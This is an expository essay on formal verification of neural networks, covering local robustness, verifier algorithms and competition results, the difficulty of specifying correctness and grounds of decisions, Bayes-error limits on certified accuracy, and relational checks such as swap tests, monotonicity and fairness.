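# Verifying generalisation and understanding in deep networks: properties beyond local robustness

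## What a verifier checks, and what local robustness leaves open

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about what a trained network computes. It grew out of software verification, in which engineers prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Most of the proofs so far concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. This property matters because a tiny change can cause a dangerous error. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light in which turning one pixel green changes the network's answer to "green light". But a locally robust network can still be wrong on many of the inputs it will receive, or right for reasons that will stop holding. Checks for those failures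 use the same basic methods as checks for local robustness, so this section explains those methods first.

### A network as a function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another list. In an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each class of object. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network computes its outputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In verification work, this function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network does well on a collection of examples. They are then fixed, so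 the trained network is an ordinary but very long formula.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example small enough to work by hand, with inputs x1 and x2 and outputs y1 and y2:

- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2)
- y1 = z3 and y2 = −2·z3 − z4

For the input (1, 0), both z1 and z2 equal 1, so z3 is 4, z4 is 1, and the outputs are 4 and −9. For (0, 1), x1 − x2 is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the outputs are 1 and −2.

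### Testing and verification

In both trials, y1 was greater than y2. Testing a million more inputs could not prove that y2 never exceeds y1, because there are infinitely many inputs. Verification means proving it for every input, which takes only a short argument here. Both z3 and z4 are ReLU outputs, so neither is ever negative. It follows that y1 is never negative and y2 is never positive, so y2 cannot exceed y1.

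In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain the difference between testing and verification in terms of bounds. An engineer whose tests find n failing inputs knows that at least n such inputs exist. The engineer would like to know that at most n exist, but no amount of testing on a large input space can show that. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

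A verifier is a program that looks for such arguments automatically. Its user supplies a network and a verification query, which always has the same form: is there an input satisfying condition P for which the network's output satisfies the unwanted condition Q? In the example above, P allows every input and Q is "y2 exceeds y1". The question is about the bad case, so "no" is the good answer. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, a query has two possible answers:

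- **SAT** (satisfiable): such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. Anyone can run the network on it and see the failure.
- **UNSAT** (unsatisfiable): no such input exists, and the property holds for every input that satisfies P.

In practice a verifier may also run out of time or report "unknown", which establishes nothing either way.

### Local robustness

Local robustness is the property that researchers have put into this form most often. Let f be the network, x a given input, and e the largest change allowed. The network is locally robust at x if

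for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here argmax selects the class with the highest score, and ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far x′ lies from x. The most common measure is the largest change in any single input value, so each value may move by up to e independently of the rest. With e = 1/255, each colour value in an ordinary digital image may shift by one of its 255 steps. In the query, P is "x′ lies within e of x" and Q is "some other class scores at least as high as the network's answer at x". The input's maximal safe radius is the largest e for which the network's answer stays the same, and a larger radius counts as a better result.

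The definition above compares the network's output at each x′ in the neighbourhood with its own output at x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's formal definition is stricter. It requires the network to give every x′ the correct label of x, so a network that misclassifies x fails, and checking it requires knowing the correct label of x. Both definitions assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood.

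### How verifiers work, and on what sizes

The small network above illustrates the main methods. Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1 and the user wants to know how large y1 can get. The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the layers. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 2, and y1, which equals z1 + 3·z2, is at most 8. This bound is valid but loose, because interval arithmetic ignores that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs. The unit z1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so they cannot both equal 2 at once.

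A tighter method, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between straight lines and keeps every bound as a formula in the original inputs. For a sum s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) never exceeds s/2 + 1. Substituting this bound for z1 and z2 gives y1 ≤ 2·x1 − x2 + 4, which is at most 7. Finding the exact maximum requires splitting into four cases, according to whether each of the two first-layer sums is positive. In each case y1 is linear in the inputs, so its maximum is easy to find, and the largest of the four is 6, at (1, −1). If the property is "y1 never exceeds 6.5", this bound and the earlier, looser one are both inconclusive, and only the case split proves it.

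Two units gave four cases, and k units can give 2 to the power k, which is why exact search becomes so slow. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that checking the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. The leading tools therefore use a scheme called branch and bound, in which they compute bounds first, split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, and compute bounds again on each part. A method is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Computing bounds alone is sound but incomplete, and adding splitting makes it complete.

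The best public record of what this achieves is an annual competition. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool called α,β-CROWN came first among seven. It came first again the next year among thirteen, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The networks in the 2026 benchmarks ran from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. A few of the results, where "solved" means either a proof or a valid counterexample:

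| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100% (next best 61.5%) |
| ResNet image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| ResNet image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

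Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 set has only 18 queries, and some of them allow only one pixel to change. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out everything that plain CROWN could prove, so 80% is a share of the harder cases. Verifiers have improved on small networks. The ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools now solve them all with a limit of about two minutes per query. Yet for six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN still failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds per query, including 14% of the queries for one classifier.

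Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear step than a ReLU network. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers. One tool, ACT, solved every query on them, but the benchmark's makers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so this set would rarely reveal that a tool reports false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so I would not rely much on its 100% score here.

 

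Verification is even more limited for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes next-token checks on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that is tiny by present standards. The method certified 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. Its bounds include a safety factor of 2, chosen because sampling then found no violations, which is weaker than a proof. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the usual tools must hold all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor, and a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They spread the weights over two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and produced bit-for-bit identical bounds.

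An UNSAT answer is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool in the main track, and one from α,β-CROWN. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1). It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in the usual 32-bit format an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a very slightly larger input gives 0.93749994. Such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs. Checking the actual program code would avoid the problem, but when Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the tools gave correct verdicts for an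 average of only 11% of them.

### Two networks with the same training record

Suppose, though, that the verifier is perfect and the network is tiny. A robustness certificate can still favour the wrong network. Take the task of saying whether one number, x1, exceeds another, x2, and suppose that in the training data x2 is always 2. Consider two networks, each a single weighted sum:

- Network A computes x1 − x2.
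- Network B computes x1 − 2.

In both networks, a positive score means "x1 is larger". They give identical scores on the training data and on any test set collected in the same way. Network A has the right rule, but Network B ignores x2.

Both networks score 1 at the training input (3, 2), and both are right. To check local robustness there, we let each input move by at most e. For A, the worst case lowers x1 to 3 − e and raises x2 to 2 + e, which leaves a score of 1 − 2e, so the answer holds for every e below 0.5. Moving x2 has no effect on B, so its worst score is 1 − e and its answer holds for every e below 1. Across the training data, B's radius is |x1 − 2| and A's is half of that. B gets the better robustness certificate even though its rule is wrong, because it ignores x2, an input that matters.

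With e = 0.6, the query for A has a counterexample, (2.4, 2.6), where A's score is −0.2 and its answer changes. But 2.4 does not exceed 2.6, so A's new answer is correct. B scores 0.4 at the same point, which gives the wrong answer, yet B passes the check. The check assumes that the correct answer is constant throughout the neighbourhood, which is false here once e exceeds 0.5. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that researchers keep neighbourhoods small because people agree that everything inside a small enough one belongs to the same class. In this example, a small enough neighbourhood removes the false verdict against A, but then both networks pass and the check no longer distinguishes them.

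The result is worse further from the training data. At (3, 5), x1 is not larger, and Network A correctly scores −2. Network B still scores 1, which is wrong, and the error is robust because B keeps its wrong answer for every e below 1. The stricter definition, which uses the ground truth, would catch this error at (3, 5), as would an ordinary test. But both require someone to try an input where x2 is not 2, and nothing in the training data suggests doing so.

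Real networks have thousands of input variables, and nobody can list in advance all the legal inputs, those on which the network is meant to be right. Checks around collected examples therefore leave open whether the network is right elsewhere and whether its answers depend on the features that make them correct. These are separate questions. If x2 were 2 in every case B met, B would never make a mistake, but it would still not be comparing the two numbers.

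## Stating the property: the candidates and why they are hard to write down

Network B has the wrong rule but got the better robustness certificate, so a check that catches B has to test a different property. The table lists six candidates. In it, f is the network, L is the set of legal inputs, and t(x) is the ground truth for x, the correct answer from a source other than the network. A concept map c is a function that measures how strongly a human concept is present in an input or an internal state. A circuit C is a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces a given behaviour.

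| Property | Formal statement | What the check needs | What passing would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness on all legal inputs | for every x in L: f(x) = t(x) | a description of L, and t on all of it | the network is never wrong on a legal input |
| Bounded error rate | Pr[f(x) ≠ t(x)] ≤ δ, for x drawn from a distribution D | D, and t on the inputs D produces | the network is rarely wrong, as long as real inputs follow D |
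| Relational property over all inputs | for every x, x′ with R(x, x′): S(f(x), f(x′)) | a relation R between inputs and a relation S between answers, but no ground truth | the answers fit together, though all of them may be wrong |
| Dependence on the right features | for every x, x′ that agree on the features in G: f(x) = f(x′) | a list G of the features that may matter | features outside G never change the answer |
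| Use of the right concepts | for every x in L with c(x) ≥ τ: f(x) is in Y | c, a threshold τ, and the set Y of answers that the concept permits | the answer respects the concept, if c reads the concept correctly |
| Right internal procedure | for every x in L: C(x) = f(x), and C carries out procedure p | C, and a precise description of p | the network reaches its answers by p |

Where outputs are numbers, "equals" means "within a stated tolerance".

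Even for Network B, the result depends on which property is checked. B fails correctness, for example at (3, 4), where it answers "x1 is larger". If x1 and x2 each take any value from 0 to 4 with equal likelihood, B is wrong on a quarter of inputs and so fails any error bound below 25%, but its error rate is zero under a distribution in which x2 is always 2. B also fails a relational property that can be checked without knowing the correct answers: swapping the two numbers should reverse the sign of the score, but B scores 1 at (3, 4) and 2 at (4, 3). A network that computed x2 − x1 would pass that check too, despite getting every unequal pair wrong. B satisfies the formula for the feature property in the table, because its answer depends on nothing other than x1 and x2. To detect that B ignores x2, the check must also require that x2 sometimes affects the answer.

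### What researchers have put into formulas

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), is an early survey of these properties. It collects those that previous work had stated, often only implicitly, and sorts them by meaning into ten classes. Some are close to local robustness. Semantic invariance, for instance, requires that the answer to "is there a car in this image?" stay the same when the car moves across the picture. Monotonicity requires that if a bank's network approves one applicant, it also approves an otherwise identical applicant who earns more. Demographic parity, a fairness property, requires that the probability of approval not depend on a sensitive attribute. Other classes concern assumptions about the input distribution, the behaviour of networks with memory over time, the coverage of a test suite, the learning algorithm, or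 the whole system around the network.

Seshia and colleagues also divide properties by how many runs it takes to expose a violation. One run is enough for a trace property, such as robustness around a particular photograph, which a single bad input refutes. A hyperproperty involves two or more runs. Monotonicity is an example, because showing that a loan model violates it requires comparing at least two decisions. Seshia and colleagues note that properties of pairs of runs are in theory not much harder to verify than properties of single runs.

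The standard tools make these properties even harder to write down. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that VNN-LIB, the query language of the annual verification competition, can refer to only one network at a time. It cannot express hyperproperties without special tooling, and it cannot refer to a network's hidden units at all. Even local robustness, which takes one line of mathematics, takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image classifier. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), the language has these limits because its designers built it for local robustness, which was what the community was checking.

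Seshia and colleagues list a property stronger than local robustness, called global robustness, which requires any two inputs that lie close together to get similar answers. If "similar" means "the same class", no useful classifier can satisfy it. If we move in steps shorter than e from an input that the network classes as a cat to one that it classes as a dog, the answer must change within a single step. Network A fails for this reason at any close pair on opposite sides of x1 = x2, where its answer ought to change. Cordeiro and colleagues mention confidence-based robustness, which permits such changes only near the network's decision boundary. This makes the property satisfiable, but a confident network with a wrong rule still satisfies it.

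### Correct answers away from the labelled points

Each local robustness check needs only one correct answer. A person labels a photograph, and the stricter definition extends that label to every point in the surrounding ball. Yang and Rinard (2019) point out in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* that no specification defines the correct output away from these labelled centres.

Even inside the ball, the borrowed label can be wrong, as it was at Network A's counterexample, (2.4, 2.6). In 2025 Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, took counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for classifiers of handwritten digits and of small photographs, and asked whether the networks' new answers were really mistakes. Some were not. One image with the label 0 had turned into something that could just as well be a 6, and the network called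 it a 6. For one digit classifier, they went through 695 counterexamples by hand and judged 79 of them spurious. For one photograph classifier, it was 35 of 615. (They give the digit rate as 12.86%, but their counts come to 11.4%.)

Yang and Rinard obtain ground truth by specifying the possible states of the world and the observation process that turns each state into an input. In their case study, the state is the position of a camera above an idealised road, given by its sideways offset and viewing angle. A short geometric formula turns each position into a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image, and the network must recover the position from the image. Each image comes from a known position, so it has a correct answer even if nobody has rendered it.

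### The set of legal inputs

The same construction defines the set of legal inputs, which is every image that some camera position in the chosen range produces. Nobody has such a formula for photographs of real roads. A person can understand what "night driving in rain" includes, but the phrase does not determine which arrays of pixel values are legal inputs.

Goodfellow and Papernot argued in 2017 that listing every point that deserves a robustness check would mean imagining every natural input that may ever arise. The neighbourhoods around those points are also somewhat arbitrary, since the true region in which the class stays constant is presumably larger than the usual balls and less regular in shape. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after the whole image shifts ten pixels to the left, although many pixel values change a great deal. They conclude that verification has to begin by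 defining the legal inputs, a set often much larger than any test set. It also requires deciding how to treat degenerate inputs. They note that compilers have undefined behaviour for some inputs, and a network's specification could also leave behaviour undefined for some inputs.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the relevant inputs in most cases have no precise mathematical definition, and specifications usually replace them with small regions around each training example. For the comparison task, this gives a thin strip around x2 = 2. The strip has the same gap as the training data, so it leaves out nearly every input on which Network B's error is large. Small regions around the examples are a reasonable substitute only if the examples already cover the situations that matter, which is usually in doubt.

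A second obstacle lies between the problem and the network's input vector. Cordeiro and colleagues call it the embedding gap. A network usually sits inside a larger program that encodes objects as vectors and decodes the network's output. To prove something about the program, they propose three steps:

1. Prove that the network has some property stated in terms of vectors.
2. Prove that any network with this vector property, together with its encoding and decoding, has a property stated in terms of the problem.
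3. Prove that any component with the problem-level property makes the whole program behave as required.

The second step is difficult because most vectors do not encode anything. If a program encodes "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1, an exact query allows only x = 0 or x = 1. Each such alternative greatly increases the computation needed for verification, and 20 yes/no inputs give about a million combinations. Users therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof over that range still covers the two meaningful values, but the verifier may also return a counterexample at 0.97, which does not correspond to any possible case.

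For some networks, the intended property is easy to state formally. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance take five measurements, including the distance and relative speed of another aircraft. Their engineers required that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and that condition can be written as intervals on the five inputs. It is harder to write down for a network that takes camera images, because no input variable represents "directly ahead".

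### The cost of covering every input

Yang and Rinard's road example had both a set of legal inputs and a ground truth, so it gives an idea of how much computation a complete check takes. They divided the camera positions into 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 length units by 0.1 degrees. For each tile they computed an interval for every pixel, used a verifier to bound the network's outputs over those intervals, and compared the bounds with the true positions in the tile. The optimisation took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

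The proof shows that the network's estimate of the offset is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres at the suggested scale, and that its estimate of the angle is never wrong by more than 7.13 degrees. Sampling found errors as large as 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the bounds are not very loose. For 99% of the positions, the guaranteed offset error is below 2.65 units.

But this world has only two variables. Adding a third, such as brightness in 1,000 steps, would give 960 million tiles, and at the same speed the check would take about 20 months. Larger tiles would not solve this, because each one is harder to solve, and in these experiments the total time rose again once tiles were larger than 0.2. Small regions, such as tiles or balls, are easier to check partly because few units switch inside them. In the small network with units z1 to z4 from the previous section,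 if both inputs stay within 0.1 of (1, 0), every sum that enters a ReLU stays positive, so the network is a single linear formula there and bounding it is trivial. Over the full range from −1 to 1, the first layer alone gives four cases.

### Why behaviour does not settle the grounds

The grounds of a decision are the features or internal steps it depends on, and a faster verifier would not make them easier to specify. If x2 really is 2 in every legal input, no query about inputs in L and the resulting outputs can separate Networks A and B. Someone has to pick an input outside L, such as (3, 4), and decide how the network should respond to it. Cordeiro and colleagues hold that a network should never receive such inputs in normal operation, and that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour if it does. That rule is sensible for checking correctness, but a check on grounds that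 followed it would have no inputs on which to tell the two networks apart.

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, so even agreement on every possible input would not show that they follow the same internal steps. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on automatically discovering circuits with provable guarantees, starts from the ordinary verification query. A claim about a circuit fits such a query only when restated as a claim about outputs, for example that the circuit alone gives the same outputs as the whole network. Showing that the circuit carries out a particular procedure requires a separate argument.

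The problem of ground truth also arises for concepts. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) formalises a property of this type by attaching a learned function to one of the network's layers to detect whether an input meets a condition that is hard to state in pixels. Verification then means checking whether any input makes this function output "yes" while the network's output is dangerous. The method assumes that a function with a perfect record on its training examples is also perfect on every other input, which is a strong assumption, as Network B shows.

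### Classes that touch or overlap

Sometimes a check fails because no fully accurate classifier could pass it. Let x1 and x2 range from 0 to 4 again, with e = 0.5. Network A is right everywhere, so its answer must change within the neighbourhood of any input where x1 and x2 differ by less than 1, because the correct answer changes there. These inputs make up 7/16 of the total. A's certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a verifier can prove that the network gives the input's correct label throughout the neighbourhood, is therefore at most 9/16, or about 56%. A rule that answers "larger" only when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1 is wrong on 22% of inputs, yet it can reach a certified robust accuracy of 62.5%, so training to maximise this measure would favour it over A.

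Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, prove a general version. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a task. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, like a blurred photograph that might show a cat or the back of a dog. Robustness requires each example's neighbours to share its label, which amounts to blurring each class's distribution over the neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error and can raise it. They also prove that no classifier can be robust, meaning correct throughout the neighbourhood, at an input whose label is uncertain. With K classes, the share of such inputs is at least K/(K − 1) times the original Bayes error.

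For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and Sun estimated the density of each class and derived a cap of 67.49% on robust accuracy for a radius of 2/255. By 2023, the best training methods had reached a certified accuracy of 62.84%. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) have since raised this to 65.08% in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Their network also withstood a strong set of attacks on 68.39% of the images, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures and could be above or below the estimated cap. A second network, which they used as a teacher, withstood the attacks on 72.41% of the images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. That figure does not refute the cap either, because withstanding these attacks does not prove robustness.

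*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence against this by measuring how far apart the classes lie. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one value. The usual radius in such experiments is 0.031, so neighbourhoods around images of different classes do not meet. The paper also proves that for classes separated in this way, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust.

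Yang and colleagues measured the images in the collection, whereas Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution behind them. Zhang and Sun point out that more than a third of CIFAR-10 inputs did not get a single fixed label from human annotators. Their density estimate spreads each image over the region around it, and with 3,072 values per image, the resulting overlap probably depends heavily on the width of that spread. The theorems still hold, but 67.49% is better read as a rough estimate than as an upper bound.

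Low scores may also come from too little data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Weakening the property sometimes helps. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that when only most of an input's neighbours must be classified correctly, the limit on robust accuracy corresponds to the limit for full robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood.

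### The regress objection

Properties like "the network recognises dogs" may be impossible to specify. A complete specification of "contains a dog" would have to settle, for every array of pixels, whether it shows a dog. Any rule that did this would itself be a perfect dog classifier, making the network unnecessary. Seshia and colleagues make a similar claim, that for tasks that mimic human perception, a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. *Generate and Verify* (2020) likewise calls it impossible to specify such properties directly in a form that verifiers can analyse.

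Yang and Rinard's specification starts from the scene, whereas the objection depends on starting from the image. Rendering a known scene is much easier than recovering a scene from its picture. They know of no tractable way to decide whether their camera could have taken a given image, so their specification would be a very poor substitute for the network. It was still enough to bound the network's error on every legal input.

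Such a proof covers only the simulator's world, here a road, its lines and a blank sky. Some researchers therefore use a learned simulator. *Generate and Verify* connects a decoder, a network that turns scene descriptions into images, to the network under test, so that the verifier can analyse both together. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts generative models of real-world changes into the specification, and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as those models. If the model draws fog badly, the proof does not cover real fog. The regress returns in a weaker form, because someone now has to check the simulator. That can be easier than checking the classifier, since people can compare rendered images with real ones.

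Reference models are another source of answers. Afzal and colleagues ran nine other digit classifiers on each original image and accepted every label that got at least three votes. The verifier then searched only for counterexamples outside the accepted labels. On the digit network they had examined by hand, the share of spurious counterexamples fell to 22 of 682, or 3.2%. The vote was less reliable for identifying individual spurious counterexamples. It caught only 35 of 79 for the digit network, and 8 of 35 for the photograph network, where 13 classifiers voted. Reference models can also share a fault. If all of them learned from data in which x2 was always 2, they might all compute x1 − 2.

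Partial specifications avoid the regress. The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder ahead only excludes one piece of wrong advice in one kind of situation, and monotonicity does not determine who deserves a loan. Such rules are easy to write because they leave most of the task open, so a network can satisfy many of them and still be wrong. But a violation is a definite error, and finding one does not require a perfect classifier. The objection holds for a complete specification of "contains a dog" in pixels, but few safety requirements need a complete specification.

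### Choosing a check

Anyone commissioning a check should settle the property first, then the set of inputs, then the kind of guarantee. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency brake. The requirement on the whole system is precise: while the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle must stay above a fixed minimum. The engineer has to derive from this a property of the camera network, perhaps that it reports an obstacle whenever one is within stopping distance. Seshia and colleagues warn that the constraints they can derive from a system requirement can guide the search for counterexamples but do not amount to a specification of the network.

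This property needs ground truth, which restricts the choice of inputs. Simulated scenes come with correct answers and a formula for the whole set, but they omit anything the simulator doesn't model. Recorded drives show real conditions, but only those that someone has filmed and labelled. If correct answers aren't available, the engineer has to state a different property, for instance a relational one requiring that a detected obstacle is still detected when the scene gets slightly darker.

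The engineer chooses the guarantee last because the other two choices limit it. With a simulator that has two or three parameters, the engineer may be able to prove the property for every scene. With recorded drives, the engineer can bound the error rate on similar drives or search for failures. Goodfellow and Papernot write that such bounds come from statistical learning theory and are often too conservative for engineers to use. A search that finds no failures provides even weaker assurance. If the guarantee is too hard to obtain, the engineer can shrink the input set or accept a probability in place of a proof, and should report either change with the result. Replacing the property with one that the tools handle well is riskier, because a network like B may then pass the check.

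## Checks that need no correct answers: comparing runs and comparing networks

The swap test in the previous section revealed an error in Network B without needing a label, because a network that predicts x1 is larger both before and after a swap must be wrong at least once. Such a check can compare runs of one network on several inputs, or runs of several networks on one input. An ordinary verifier accepts a single network and a single query, so the user must first combine the runs into one larger network.

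### Joining two runs into one network

The swap check uses two copies of the network under test, with identical weights. One copy receives (x1, x2), the other receives (x2, x1), and the check adds their scores. The combined system is an ordinary network with two inputs and one output. The two scores should cancel, so the output should be zero for every pair of inputs.

Network A computes x1 − x2, so its scores on (x1, x2) and (x2, x1) always sum to zero, and it passes. Network B computes x1 − 2, so its two scores sum to x1 + x2 − 4. A verifier that searches for a non-zero sum can return (3, 5), where the sum is 4. B scores 1 at (3, 5) and 3 at (5, 3), so it answers "x1 is larger" both times.

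The share of violations also puts a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose both numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 5. B gives the same answer in both orders when both numbers are above 2 or both are below 2, which happens for 52% of pairs. Exactly one of those two answers is wrong, so B must be wrong on at least 26% of inputs. This is also its exact error rate, because B is right in both orders on all other pairs. Testing a few random pairs would reveal a violation this common. A verifier is worth using when violations are rare, or when someone wants to show that there are none.

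Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, give a general recipe with three parts:

1. A small hand-written network produces the group of inputs to compare.
2. Each input in the group goes to its own copy of the network under test.
3. A second hand-written network combines all the inputs and outputs into one number, which is non-negative exactly when the property holds.

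The verifier must then show that this number is never negative. Boetius and Leue prove that the joined network passes if and only if the original network has the relational property. The hand-written parts, unlike trained networks, must be exact, and they can be built from ReLUs. For instance, the larger of two numbers a and b is ReLU(a − b) + b.

The construction is easy to write down but can take a lot of computation to check. Two copies of a network with k ReLUs have 2k ReLUs in total, so the worst-case number of cases rises from 2^k to 2^(2k). The verifier must also support networks whose parts branch and rejoin. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the last two verification competitions, supports them, but Boetius and Leue ran no experiments with it.

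### Monotonicity, fairness and global robustness

To check monotonicity, the first hand-written network takes two values for one chosen input, such as a loan applicant's income, and sends the smaller one to one copy and the larger one to the other. The other inputs are the same for both copies. The copy with the larger value must never give a lower output (or, in the opposite version, a higher one). Networks A and B both pass the versions that fit the comparison task. A's score rises with x1 and falls with x2. B's score also rises with x1, and it passes the opposite version for x2 because its score does not change with x2.

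Relational formulas are easy to get wrong. Boetius and Leue's printed definition of monotonicity orders the two values of the chosen input but sets no condition on the other inputs. Taken literally, it could hold only for a network whose output doesn't depend on those other inputs, because the output would have to be the same whenever the chosen input had the same value. A verifier would return counterexamples for almost every sensible network, and the user would have to notice that the formula was wrong.

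Dependency fairness requires that a network's answer stay the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, changes. If the attribute has K values, the joined network contains K copies, one for each value, which share all the other inputs. Boetius and Leue themselves consider this criterion too simple. A designer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, which does not make decisions fair in practice. The criterion also does not test whether the network should ignore the attribute. In the comparison task, if x2 is treated as the sensitive attribute, B passes and A fails, although ignoring x2 is wrong for comparing two numbers. The same formula applies to a loan decision, where ignoring gender may be right.

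One version of global robustness limits how far the outputs for any two nearby inputs may differ:

for every x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ e: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ d

This version suits controllers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, whose actions should not change drastically between similar situations. Requiring nearby inputs to get the same class is too strict for classifiers, because even a correct classifier has to change its answer at the decision boundary.

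### Adding a condition on confidence

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, repair the property by ignoring inputs on which the network is unsure. Their measure of confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these numbers. The repaired property is:

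for every x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ e and conf(x) > κ: class(x) = class(x′)

At a decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest confidence, so neither can have a confidence above 0.5. With a threshold κ well above 0.5, the property allows the answer to change within a strip around the boundary.

A wrong rule can still pass, and B passes more easily than A. With two classes, a score of s gives a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−|s|)), so a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a score of about 2.2. Moving both inputs by e changes A's score by up to 2e, so A passes at κ = 0.9 for every e up to about 1.1. B's score changes by at most e, so B passes for every e up to about 2.2. B's radius is twice A's, as in the local check, but here it applies over the whole input space.

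Verifiers built for piecewise linear functions cannot handle softmax directly. Athavale and colleagues replaced it with an approximation made of maxima and 35 straight segments, and joined two copies of the network as input to Marabou, an existing verifier. The approximation is accurate for two classes, but its error bound grows with the number of classes. With five classes, the bound is about 0.34, so proving a property for confidences above 0.9 requires proving it for every input to which the approximate network gives a confidence above about 0.56.

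They tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four data sets about people. For a network that rates credit risk, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For the other three networks, which predict income, reoffending and success in the bar exam, it proved robustness at every threshold above 0.5, in at most 50 seconds per query. Those proofs may be less impressive than they look. With two classes, as in the income and bar exam tasks, confidence never falls below 0.5, so the property at these thresholds is nearly the same as the unrepaired one. A network that satisfies it can hardly change its answer as its continuous inputs vary. The bar exam network is 94% accurate, but a constant answer would score about as well if nearly all the students in the data passed.

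The same method gives more informative results when it is used to check fairness, by pairing inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute. For the reoffending network, the verifier found an input with a confidence above 0.99 whose predicted class changed with the person's ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.999, it proved in almost three hours that no such input exists. An audit with a few matched pairs could easily have missed the failure at 0.99, and a user who trusts only confident answers would have acted on that prediction.

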